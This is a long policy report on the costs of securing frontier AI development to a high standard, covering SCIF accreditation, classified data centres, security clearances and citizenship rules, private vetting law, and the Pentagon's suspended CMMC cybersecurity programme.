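A developer would do better to build one large secure office than many small ones, because every SCIF needs its own design, alarm system, access controls and soundproof door. Adamo Security, a company that builds SCIFs, explains in *The top factors and applications that increase the price* that halving a 600-square-foot room does not halve the price.

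### Waiting for approval

A contractor cannot use a finished SCIF for secrets until the government accredits it. Industry representatives said in March 2026 that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). DCSA authorises computer systems faster, in 64 days on average against a limit of 90. The representatives also warned that a new government tool for assessing TEMPEST risk tended to rate every case as high risk, which would force companies to spend heavily on refitting buildings.

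Delays cost money that the old cost survey did not count. At the same meeting, a Pentagon official described an Air Force trial that cut the time needed to give contractors access to the most sensitive intelligence by 60% to 80%. The trial recovered about $100 million a year in billable working time. It covered one step in the process at one military department, yet the saving equals about 7% of what industry reported spending on security in 2017.

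A developer without government work could not join the queue for accreditation. For a military SCIF, an official must first certify that there is a clear operational need and that no existing SCIF would serve, according to the US Navy's construction command (NAVFAC 2022). The developer could still build to the same standard and do its own accreditation, as the draft SL5 standard proposes, which would avoid a wait of a year or more.

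Small contractors and universities often cannot afford a secure facility of their own, which shuts them out of classified work. Congress therefore approved a trial in which they can do secret and top-secret work on a provider's shared systems. Shared facilities would help a small AI company test a sensitive model, but they would help a leading developer less, because its models need more computing power than such a provider is likely to offer.

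Foreign ties are another obstacle. A foreign-owned company may need the government to determine that giving it access to certain secrets serves the national interest. Even an American-owned contractor has to declare its agreements with foreign persons, and industry representatives say that answering one question on the form can take months of internal work. AI developers would have a lot to declare because they raise money abroad and sell to customers in many countries.

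### Classified data centres

In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in data centres for US government agencies, with nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity, or about $38 billion a gigawatt. The full amount is more than 30 times what all cleared contractors reported spending on security in 2017, although most of it will buy computers rather than protection.

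Commercial AI data centres do not appear to be cheaper than the government capacity. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners described their Stargate project as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion a gigawatt. Amazon's figure for government capacity is lower per gigawatt, but the two figures are not comparable enough to show that government capacity costs less. Both come from announcements, not records of spending, and Amazon's is an upper limit. insideHPC's *AWS to Invest up to $50B in AI Supercomputing* (2025) reports that agencies will have access to Amazon's own Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's, and a company can equip a data centre more cheaply with chips it designs itself.

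Amazon's plan covers three groups of data centres: one for top-secret work, one for secret work and one, called GovCloud, for sensitive but unclassified work. According to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*, all three are physically and logically separate from Amazon's commercial cloud. Amazon has not said how it will divide the money or the power among them, so the cost of the top-secret part is unknown.

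The comparison does suggest that the extra cost of secure construction is small next to the cost of chips. The Corps of Engineers' formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre occupies 400,000 square feet and costs $3.8 billion, in line with Amazon's figure. For a large, shielded building under the highest threat, the formula adds about $680 a square foot, or $272 million in total, which is 7% of the data centre's cost. The real share might be twice as high, because the Corps designed its formula for offices, building prices have risen since 2012, and the shielded rack enclosures in the draft SL5 standard would cost extra, but even then the added cost would be much less than the price of the computers.

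Delay could easily cost more than the shielding. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, modelled the finances of commercial data centres and found that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime. If a developer had to leave a finished data centre idle for the 12 to 18 months that contractors now wait for accreditation, it would lose $500 million to $750 million, roughly two to three times the Corps-based estimate for construction. The developer could reduce the loss by having inspectors approve the building in stages during construction.

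Cloud companies have faced such waits. In December 2020, Microsoft announced that it had built a cloud for top-secret work and was seeking accreditation. It made the service generally available eight months later, in August 2021. In May 2024, the company disclosed that it had spent 18 months preparing an isolated version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies, which still had to test and accredit it. Within a week, OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-4o, to the public. An agency can tolerate being one model behind, but the same delay would be far more serious for a developer, whose income depends on having the newest model.

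### RAND's secure inference design

RAND's design for SL5 inference centres, published in August 2026, divides the building's systems into strictly separate parts and connects them through data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components do what their specifications require. Each part would have only the features it needs, because every extra feature gives an attacker something to exploit.

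*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a data centre with fixed software, tight limits on connections and access, custom-built systems and as few people on site as possible. It would run intermittently, for users who can wait for their answers. RAND's summary of the design gives no price, but these restrictions give some sense of the cost.

These choices save money on guards and vetting because hardly anyone enters the building, but they add much more to the cost of computing. A data centre that is available 80% of the time needs 25% more equipment to do the same work as one that runs all the time. On a $3.8 billion site, where most of the money goes on equipment, that could add more to the cost than the secure building does.

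Comer and Young also see little to gain from adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre. If they are right, a developer could not reach SL5 by upgrading its existing data centres. It would need new ones for its protected models and would have to keep the old ones for training, research and customers who expect an immediate reply. The cost of protection would then include a second set of computers, unless the developer could move enough work from the old sites to keep both sets busy.

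### How contractors get the money back

Defence contractors accept these expenses largely because the government repays many of them. A contractor that wants classified work signs an agreement with the Department of Defense to "provide and maintain" a system of security controls. The agreement does not commit any government money, but the contractor recovers its spending through its contracts, where security can count as an allowable cost, meaning one it may charge to the government.

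To qualify, an expense must be reasonable in amount, connected to the government's work, and not of a kind that federal contracting rules exclude. The rules specifically allow spending on guards, security equipment and military security requirements. A company that builds a secure room for a single contract can charge that contract directly. If a guard force protects the whole site, the company includes the expense in its overhead and divides it among all the work done there.

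Suppose a contractor spends $10 million a year on site security, and 80% of the work at the site is for the government under contracts that repay costs. The government repays $8 million, and the company's other customers have to cover the remaining $2 million. The contractor recovers the cost of a building more slowly, because it can charge only each year's depreciation. A $40 million facility with a 20-year life would bring in at most $2 million a year, so the company has to pay the $40 million up front and depends on the contracts lasting to recover it.

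Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays the agreed sum whatever the work costs, so the contractor must absorb any security spending its bid didn't cover. But its competitors for classified work must meet the same security rules, so they have similar expenses to include in their bids.

Amazon is taking more risk than a traditional contractor. It is committing its own capital to new data centres before agencies have used them, and it will have to earn the money back from what agencies pay for computing. The law does not require this investment, but Amazon expects to have customers who need classified computing and cannot use an ordinary cloud.

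A developer that sells mainly to the public has no customer to repay its security costs for most of its work. If 2% of its business came from government contracts that repay costs, and it spread a $1 billion security programme evenly over all its business, it could recover about $20 million, provided the government agreed to share the expense of protecting a model built for everyone. Agencies also commonly buy commercial software at a set price without examining what it cost to make, and under those contracts the developer could not claim any security spending as an allowable cost. It could try to charge all its customers more, but a competitor with weaker security could undercut it.

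## Security clearances and the loss of researchers

For a large AI developer, the wait for a top-secret clearance and the eligibility rules matter far more than the cost of the background investigation, which is negligible at about $5,900. A contractor's employee now waits about eight months on average for a top-secret clearance, and a researcher who is not a US citizen generally cannot get one at all.

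### From sponsor to continuous checks

A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor anyone who seeks a clearance, and only for work that requires access to secrets. *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for employers by Jones, says that contractors may request only as many clearances as they need and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. A developer without classified work therefore could not put its researchers through the process as a precaution. The company would also need its own clearance, which requires a security officer who is a US citizen, according to Jones's *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*.

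The candidate fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts and drug use. Lying on it is a federal crime. Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph test and a psychological or medical examination. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, the process takes an average of 9 to 12 months for people joining those agencies, and an existing clearance may not shorten it.

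Investigators then check criminal, credit and other records and interview the candidate and people who know them. DCSA, the Pentagon agency that also inspects contractors, carries out about 95% of the government's investigations. An adjudicator then weighs the findings against government-wide guidelines and decides whether the candidate is eligible.

Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records have almost entirely replaced the new investigations that cleared employees used to go through every few years. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government, estimates in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that the automated checks find problems in high-risk posts three years earlier. They produce about 1.13 new alerts a quarter for every hundred people, so a developer with 1,000 cleared researchers could expect about 45 a year.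 An unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new project.

### How long it takes

Officials publish several figures for the length of the process, and the shortest ones leave out much of the wait.

| What the figure measures | Days | Period | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, high-risk posts | 67 | April to June 2026 | Fastest 90% |
| Investigation only, high-risk posts | 82 | April to June 2026 | All |
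| Whole process, high-risk posts, government-wide | 148 | January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% |
| Whole process, top secret, contractor staff | 243 | Mid-2026 | All |
| Preliminary decision to let someone start, high-risk posts | 24 | April to June 2026 | Those that agencies reported |

Investigations for high-risk posts, which include those that need a top-secret clearance, have become much faster. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* reports a fall from 157 days to 60, but the council's main report for the same quarter gives 67. The 60 may be out of date, since the previous quarter's supplement gave the same number.

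The full clearance process runs from when an agency starts collecting the candidate's information until the adjudicator's decision is recorded. For top-secret cases, it averaged 205 days in the last quarter of 2025 and 148 days in the first quarter of 2026. The Performance Accountability Council projected 146 days for April to June, against a target of 75.

These government-wide averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. If investigations averaged 67 days for the fastest 90% and 82 days for all cases, the slowest tenth averaged around 217 days. Researchers who have lived in several countries and have relatives and former colleagues abroad seem more likely than most candidates to fall into that group.

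For a developer, the contractor figure is the most useful because it covers private employees and includes the slow cases. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports that the 243 days consist of 20 to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. In June 2026, DCSA said that AI was cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But even if every investigation took a single day, a contractor's employee would still wait almost five months unless the other two stages also became faster.

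Demand could also undo some of the progress. DCSA's backlog rose from about 101,000 cases in March 2026 to 121,000 in June. In September, the government's own cybersecurity agency had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

### How accurate the times are

In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the Government Accountability Office checked 42 figures on clearance timeliness for seven agencies in one quarter of fiscal 2024. It found that 36 were wrong, a third of them by 20% or more. The sample was not representative, so the error rate may differ elsewhere, but the main cause of the errors affected 95% of all clearances.

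The cause was a mistake in how DCSA excluded the slowest cases. It should have removed the slowest tenth by total time and then calculated every average from the rest. Instead, it also removed the slowest tenth separately for each phase, so a case with a long investigation could be left out of the investigation average but still count in the others. At one agency, the correct calculation raised the average time to start a case from 28 days to 36.

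The official times also left out up to 15 days that candidates spent completing and correcting their forms. Both problems made the process look faster than it was. DCSA says it has corrected its method for data from October 2024 onwards, so the 2026 figures should be more accurate. But GAO reported in July 2026 that the intelligence director's office, which collects the data, still had not addressed the data's reliability.

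Published figures for investigation times change after release. The Performance Accountability Council first reported that top-secret investigations took 57 days by the end of March 2026, but its next report gave 90 days for that quarter. The earlier figure may cover only the quarter's last weeks, but the council did not explain the difference. A developer planning its hiring would be safer allowing eight months to a year for a clearance than five months.

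### Starting before the final decision

Most people the government vets start work sooner than that. An agency can make a preliminary decision after reviewing the candidate's forms, fingerprints and a few revealing records, while the full investigation continues. The council estimates that about 80% of workers can start this way, although only about half of agencies supplied data. Across 13 agencies in 2025, the practice saved an average of 132 days per case.

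Contractors use a separate procedure called temporary eligibility, which lets an employee see some classified information early if nothing adverse has turned up. It normally lasts no more than a year, employees cannot appeal if the government withdraws it, and non-citizens cannot have it. Nobody publishes current waiting times, but Jones cites an average of about seven days in 2022.

Letting new employees start before their clearances are decided would keep many of them useful, but it weakens protection against foreign intelligence services. A carefully prepared agent is likely to have clean records, and the slower interviews are most likely to reveal a problem. A developer could sensibly let new researchers begin on smaller models and keep them away from its most valuable weights until the final clearance decision.

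### What it costs

For the year from October 2026, DCSA (2025) charges agencies $5,890 for a top-secret investigation, or $6,361 for priority service. The Pentagon pays $6,240 for a version that includes adjudication. Extra work on a candidate's foreign ties can add $990. Continuous checks cost $6.95 to $7.90 a month per person.

For 1,000 researchers, investigations at the standard rate would cost $5.9 million, and checks at the higher monthly rate would cost about $95,000 a year. The price of a standard-rate investigation has changed little since fiscal 2018, when it was $5,596, according to DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources*. Whether a contractor has to pay the charge depends on its contract.

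Waiting costs much more. A developer that pays a researcher $500,000 a year spends about $333,000 over 243 days, more than 50 times the price of the investigation. The researcher would probably do some useful work in that time, but losing even a fifth of their output would cost the developer about $67,000.

Hiring someone who already has a clearance avoids most of this. Transferring a clearance within the Defense Department takes a day or two. Jones says employers therefore pay more for cleared staff, but does not say how much more. The premium might persuade an ordinary software engineer to take a job, but it would do little for a developer that needs one of the few people who know how to train a very large model, because hardly any of them are already cleared.

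### The citizenship rule

Only US citizens, including naturalised citizens, are eligible for an ordinary clearance. A second nationality does not in itself disqualify an applicant, but adjudicators consider whether foreign relatives or loyalties could expose the applicant to pressure.

The main exception is a limited access authorisation. The government can grant one to a non-citizen who has rare skills that a particular contract urgently needs, if no suitable citizen is readily available. It covers information up to secret, not top secret, and only material that the United States could release to the person's own country, so in practice it would give a Chinese researcher nothing useful.

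A close ally can also clear its own citizens, and the US government can then share particular information with them under an agreement between the two countries. This could help with British staff in London, for example, but both governments would have to cooperate.

Becoming a citizen takes too long to solve the problem. Most permanent residents must wait five years before they can apply, and many researchers from India and China wait years for permanent residence first.

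### How many researchers would lose access

The leading developers do not publish their researchers' nationalities. The best-known estimate comes from MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute, which looked at where researchers with papers accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022 had studied. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 37% had taken their first degree in the United States and 63% abroad, including 38% in China.

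A foreign undergraduate degree is a poor measure of citizenship, because many of these researchers have since become US citizens. But there is no sign that developers now depend much less on foreign talent. In June 2025, Meta named 11 researchers it had recruited for its new superintelligence laboratory. All were immigrants and seven were from China, according to the New York Times.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and the 63% applies to them. If about half of that 63% had become citizens, roughly 300 researchers would still be foreign nationals. If almost none had, the number would be about 600. Requiring every researcher to hold a clearance would exclude these foreign nationals. If 10% of the citizens also refused to apply or failed to get a clearance, the developer would have 630 cleared researchers in the first case and 360 in the second.

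The effect on small specialist teams could be worse than these totals imply. If a project depends on five particular experts and each has a 70% chance of being a citizen, the chance that all five are eligible is about 17%. If each has a 40% chance, it falls to about 1%, and the developer would nearly always have to replace someone or split up the team.

Now suppose that only 50 posts require a clearance. Foreign nationals would hold 15 of them in the low case and 30 in the high case. The developer could move these people to other research instead of dismissing them, and it would have several hundred citizens who could be considered as replacements. This would still disrupt some important projects, but the developer could keep most of its researchers.

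### People who could qualify but would not come

The government's own Performance Accountability Council writes that many otherwise qualified candidates have given up on government work rather than go through its vetting. The Council does not say how many, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency does not plan to start surveying candidates about the process until December 2027.

Several conditions of a security clearance seem likely to deter AI researchers in particular. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence accept a lifelong duty to submit related writing for government review before publishing it. Cleared staff must also report foreign travel, usually in advance. The economist Scott Stern found in 2004 that biologists with several job offers tended to accept lower pay from employers that let them publish. However, AI developers already keep much of their best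 work secret, so many of their researchers have accepted some limits on publishing.

Drug use is another obstacle. California allows adults to use marijuana, but federal law does not, and the questionnaire covers illegal drug use over several years. Current use disqualifies a candidate, though past use may not. In 2014, then FBI director James Comey complained that the bureau's drug policy made it hard to recruit computer specialists.

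Questions about family affect China-born citizens most, since adjudicators may worry that the Chinese government could pressure them through parents in China. A researcher might be eligible for a clearance but reasonably expect a long investigation with an uncertain result. That researcher could instead work elsewhere, including at a competitor that requires no clearance.

The closest evidence comes from American universities. In 2018, the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to the investigation of many academics. The department ended the campaign in 2022 after critics said it unfairly targeted people of Chinese descent. *Caught in the Crossfire*, a 2023 paper by Yu Xie and colleagues, reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, of whom 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61%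 had thought about leaving the country. The number of China-born scientists who left rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021.

Those departures had other causes too, including the pandemic and generous offers from Chinese universities, and scientists with a grievance may have been more willing to answer the survey. *Building a Wall Around Science*, a comparison by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, deals with some of these problems. It found that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enrol in an American doctoral programme. Those who did enrol became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead.

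AI researchers seem to have been less likely to leave. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. High pay and access to computing power presumably helped keep them. None of this evidence measures how people would respond to vetting by their own employer, which is less frightening than a criminal investigation. It does suggest that a developer that treated one nationality with suspicion would lose future recruits as well as existing staff.

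### Private vetting and its legal limits

A developer could avoid the citizenship rule by doing its own vetting. The draft SL5 standard's five sensitivity levels would allow a company to admit a foreign researcher it had vetted thoroughly. The company could finish the vetting in weeks if it had enough investigators. But it could not search intelligence files, and a candidate who lied to it would usually risk losing the job but not going to prison.

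Several laws restrict what the company could do:

- **Background checks.** The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer to get written permission before it buys a background report, and to show the candidate the report before rejecting them because of it.
- **Polygraphs.** A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants, or on staff outside specific investigations.
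- **Drug questions.** Since 2024, California has prohibited most employers from asking applicants about past marijuana use. The state makes an exception for jobs that require a federal clearance.
- **Monitoring.** California gives employees rights over the personal data that large companies collect about them, and Illinois requires written consent for fingerprint and face scans.
- **Restrictions after leaving.** The fifth sensitivity level would limit what former employees may do. California makes agreements not to work for a competitor void, so a developer there could enforce secrecy but not a ban on joining a rival.

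Discrimination law is probably the hardest constraint. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from treating people differently because of their national origin, and it protects foreign nationals as well as citizens. A company could ask everyone in a sensitive post about foreign contacts, but it could not exclude people because they were born in China. The Immigration and Nationality Act also prohibits employers from preferring citizens over refugees and many permanent residents. That act does not protect most temporary visa holders in this way, although some courts have interpreted an older civil rights law to do so.

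Both acts exempt security or citizenship requirements that the government imposes. A developer could therefore break the law by reserving its core posts for citizens on its own initiative, but not if a classified contract required the restriction. Companies that adopt stricter rules than the law demands risk being sued. In 2023, the Justice Department sued SpaceX for discouraging refugees and asylum recipients from applying for jobs, a practice the company had justified by citing export rules. The department dropped the case in 2025.

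### Everyone, or a small core?

Those who fear for America's lead in talent can cite Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He lost his clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of communist ties, and after returning to China in 1955 he went on to lead its missile programme. Enrico Fermi's career shows how America can gain from employing foreign researchers. He was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942.

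The wartime atomic programme also employed Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Vetting might have missed both men, since Britain had cleared Fuchs and Ding may have had a clean record when Google hired him. Restricting and monitoring what each employee can copy would protect a company against citizens as well as foreigners, without requiring anyone to leave.

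Advocates of vetting only a small core of staff argue that most researchers never need to handle the weights directly. If secure software let everyone else keep experimenting, full vetting would affect perhaps 50 people out of 1,000, and the loss of talent would be small.

This argument is much weaker for research ideas. To protect its training methods to the same standard, a developer would have to vet most of its research staff or prevent many of them from learning about one another's work. If it required clearances, it could lose access to a third or more of its researchers. Private vetting, if it proved strong enough, would let the developer keep more of them.

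## The Pentagon's cybersecurity rule for its suppliers

Since 2017, the Pentagon has required suppliers that hold sensitive but unclassified information to follow a fixed list of cybersecurity controls. For eight years it mostly took their word that they complied. It then introduced outside inspections under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). In July 2026, four months before the inspections were due to become widespread, it suspended most of them because of the cost to small companies. The controls are far weaker than SL5, but they offer a rare chance to compare what companies claimed with what inspectors found.

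### Eight years of self-reporting

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is not secret, but the government restricts who may see it. A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, obliges suppliers that hold CUI to meet 110 requirements from NIST publication SP 800-171. These cover staff training, two-factor login, risk monitoring and other ordinary good practice. Each supplier writes a plan explaining how it meets the requirements, scores itself out of 110 and sends the score to the Pentagon.

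Many suppliers did not apply the controls they had agreed to. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2019 that companies were not applying them consistently, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). In 2022 the inspector general reviewed 10 research contractors and found all 10 in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

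Ten research contractors can't represent the whole industry, and a violation may mean one missing control or fifty. The standard is also easy to fail. A company with a 98% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, would meet all 110 only about 11% of the time. The result is good evidence that full compliance was rare among contractors of this kind, but little evidence of how exposed they were.

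Government inspectors rarely visited suppliers. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that established the new system, reports they had assessed 357 companies by then, including the major prime contractors. It estimates that 8,350 medium-sized and large companies will need an outside assessment. Even if all 357 were in that group, inspectors had assessed only about 4% of them.

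A company that lied about its score ran a legal risk. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*, a blog post by a security company, cites settlements of $4.6 million by MORSE Corp and $875,000 by Georgia Tech Research Corporation, and notes that a false certification creates liability even if nobody breaks in. But a penalty deters only if the government is likely to find out. If a company thought it had a one in ten chance of paying $875,000, the expected penalty would be $87,500, which is less than many firms would spend on the controls.

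Few suppliers took up free help either. The NSA offers defence contractors threat intelligence and network scanning, and about 1,600 participants used these services in August 2025, when the Pentagon had roughly 200,000 suppliers. Some of the other suppliers may not have known about the services or may have held no sensitive information.

### What CMMC added

CMMC kept most of the existing requirements but changed who checks them. According to GAO, a supplier's CMMC level depends on the information it handles.

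| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company or, for defence-related CUI, an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

Companies at every level must also confirm each year that they still comply. At Level 2, a company can win a contract with a score of 80% if its gaps are of a permitted kind and it closes them within 180 days.

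The Pentagon planned to introduce the rule in four phases. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. Phase II would have made outside assessments a condition of many contracts from November 2026. Level 3 inspections would have followed a year later, and the whole system would have applied from November 2028.

CMMC took six years to reach Phase I, even though most of the controls it checks already existed. The Pentagon announced it in 2019, received about 750 public comments on the first rule, redesigned the programme in 2021 and finished the new rule in October 2024. If a similar scheme for AI developers began in 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would reach its first phase in 2033, well after the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be ready.

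### What the Pentagon expected it to cost

The Pentagon estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $102,000. CSIS reports that about $31,000 of this would go to the assessor. The rest would cover the company's own time preparing documents and taking part in the assessment. The highest estimate for any type of assessment in the Pentagon's 2021 plan was $117,768.

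Level 3's estimated cost is much higher because its 24 extra requirements were new to suppliers, so the Pentagon included the cost of meeting them. DefenseScoop reported the proposed rule's figures for small companies, and Potomac Officers Club's *DOD Releases Cost Projections for CMMC 2.0 Implementation* gave those for larger ones.

| Level 3 cost | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
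| One-time engineering | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Engineering each year | $490,000 | $4.1 million |
| Assessment and yearly confirmations | Over $10,000 | Over $41,000 |
| Total over three years | About $4.2 million | About $33.4 million |

The inspection accounts for well under 1% of these totals. Companies spend almost all the money on changing their systems and maintaining those changes. A Level 3 company must also pay for a Level 2 assessment first.

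GAO's *Department of Defense* (2024), a review of the final rule, gives the Pentagon's estimate of the whole programme's cost as $4.0 billion or $4.2 billion a year, depending on how heavily future costs are discounted. The requirements are modest, and the average is about $20,000 a year per supplier, but they apply to 200,000 suppliers, most of them small. The total is therefore more than twice the $1.49 billion that cleared contractors reported spending on classified information in 2017.

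### What the estimate leaves out

The Pentagon did not count the cost of meeting the 110 requirements at Level 2. It reasoned that suppliers with CUI had been contractually required to meet them since 2017, so CMMC added only the cost of proving compliance. This is fair accounting, but a company that had never installed the controls would have to buy them before its inspection, and its owner would see the whole bill as the cost of CMMC.

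The US Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) puts the total cost of compliance at up to $593,800 for a small company that needs an outside assessment. If that figure and the Pentagon's $102,000 estimate for the assessment are both right, the assessment makes up about a sixth of the total. The rest could include encryption, new login tools, a separate network for CUI, software licences and security staff.

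The SBA had pressed for a change to the programme, and its figures are upper estimates, but they still weaken the case for blaming the cost on inspections. The SBA puts the cost for a company that may assess itself at $388,600, or about 65% of the full amount. A supplier that meets the standard would therefore save only about a third by avoiding the outside check, although one that falsely claimed to meet it could save nearly everything.

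Suppliers' comments support this. The Pentagon asked for views on CMMC in July 2026. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* reports on a Federal News Network investigation of internal summaries covering 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect. Some also objected to assessors' fees.

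### How far Level 3 falls short of SL5

The Pentagon designed Level 3 for advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and patient attackers, usually backed by a state. These are nominally the same attackers that RAND's SL4 and SL5 address, but Level 3 requires much less protection. A Level 3 company can keep its network connected to the internet, let staff work in ordinary offices and employ people without clearances. It doesn't need a SCIF, TEMPEST shielding, specially designed chips or hardware limits on how quickly data can leave.

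Its measures look closer to SL3 than to SL4, though nobody has formally matched the two scales. The clearest sign of the gap is that CUI excludes classified information by definition. The Pentagon does not accept a Level 3 certificate as sufficient protection for even the lowest grade of classified material.

The $21.1 million is therefore useful mainly as a lower bound. The Corps of Engineers' formula implies that securing the building of a single 100-megawatt AI data centre would cost $272 million, more than ten times as much. A leading developer could easily afford Level 3, but would still have to pay for nearly all the expensive parts of SL5.

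AI developers can use one of the defence suppliers' methods of saving money. CSIS mentions that a contractor may set up a separate environment for CUI, so that fewer computers and employees fall under the rules. The draft SL5 standard takes a similar approach with weight enclaves. Defence suppliers have found it hard to keep this environment small because officials mark too much information as CUI or mark it inconsistently. A developer would have the same trouble if it could not decide which research ideas needed protecting.

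### Too few assessors

Phase II depended on a small pool of private assessors. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. In its rule, the Pentagon forecasts 135 outside assessments in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth. To meet the fourth-year figure, the 92 organisations would each have to complete an average of almost one a week. The forecast appears beside the count of medium-sized and large companies, so it may leave out small firms, which could add considerably to the total.

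The SBA warned that more than 120,000 small businesses would have to go through about 100 assessors to comply. That overstates how many would need an assessor, since many could have assessed themselves. Even so, experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the system needed thousands of assessors to reduce fees and waiting times.

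The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) recommended that the programme's accreditation body check whether the assessment organisations it had already authorised employed the certified staff they were supposed to have.

Pentagon officials said the phased timetable would give the assessment business time to grow, and that senior officials could waive the requirement if the business did not grow fast enough. GAO was unconvinced by the waivers, because if the Pentagon granted many of them, it would again be trusting suppliers. The Pentagon had not documented any other plan for dealing with a shortage, and it accepted GAO's recommendation to make one.

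A handful of AI developers would need far fewer inspections, so the number of inspectors should be less of a problem. But finding people qualified to inspect a weight enclave could be harder, because almost nobody has built one.

### The suspension

On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon stopped the move to Phase II and ordered a 60-day review. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the department, now called the Department of War, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's internal memo called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base quickly.

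Officials told contracting staff to remove outside Level 2 assessments and government Level 3 assessments from current solicitations and contracts, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains. The 110 requirements still apply, but suppliers have gone back to assessing themselves, and the government inspects some of them.

The decision surprised people in the industry, although complaints about cost were years old (Washington Technology, *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not*, 2026). Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). Her successor, Kirsten Davies, said in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses and that over half supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after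 industry feedback*, 2026). Companies that would save money had an obvious reason to support the pause.

Davies also argued that CMMC relies too much on assessments at a single point in time. A company can pass in March and misconfigure a server in April, and the next assessor may not come for almost three years. The criticism applies even more strongly to an AI developer, which changes its software daily. CMMC also still used a 2020 version of SP 800-171, which NIST had replaced in May 2024.

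By late October, a task force had proposed short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). They included marking CUI more clearly, giving credit for work done under other security standards, and restarting Phase II with a narrower scope. The Pentagon had not approved any of them or set a new date.

*Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys, released in August, which found that companies had become more confident without becoming better able to justify it. Both surveys came from businesses that sell compliance products or services and so had an interest in finding a problem, but the result fits what the inspector general found when suppliers last vouched for themselves.

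### Did suppliers leave?

Evidence that CMMC drove companies away is weaker than the Pentagon's announcement implies. The SBA says the pressure caused many firms to leave or consider leaving, but its statement gives no count and does not separate the two groups. Lampert and Stone, reporting for Reuters, found three aerospace companies that each had a handful of suppliers unwilling to comply with the stricter requirements. A trade association told them that some firms with commercial customers were reconsidering defence work because of accumulated regulation, of which CMMC is only one part.

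The number of defence contractors was also falling long before CMMC. Schwartz (2026) told a House committee in June that it had fallen significantly since fiscal 2010, nine years before the Pentagon announced the programme. Some departures may still be due to CMMC, since a few Pentagon offices and many prime contractors began demanding Level 2 early. CSIS reports that primes often asked for it even from subcontractors that held no CUI, in case they received some later. But the Pentagon suspended Phase II before it took effect, so nobody knows how many suppliers would have left under the full system.

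The companies most likely to leave are those with little defence work. An assessment costing $102,000 every three years comes to $34,000 a year. A firm with $2 million in annual defence sales could cover that by raising its prices 1.7%. A firm with $200,000 would need to raise them 17%, and might reasonably decide to sell to other customers instead.

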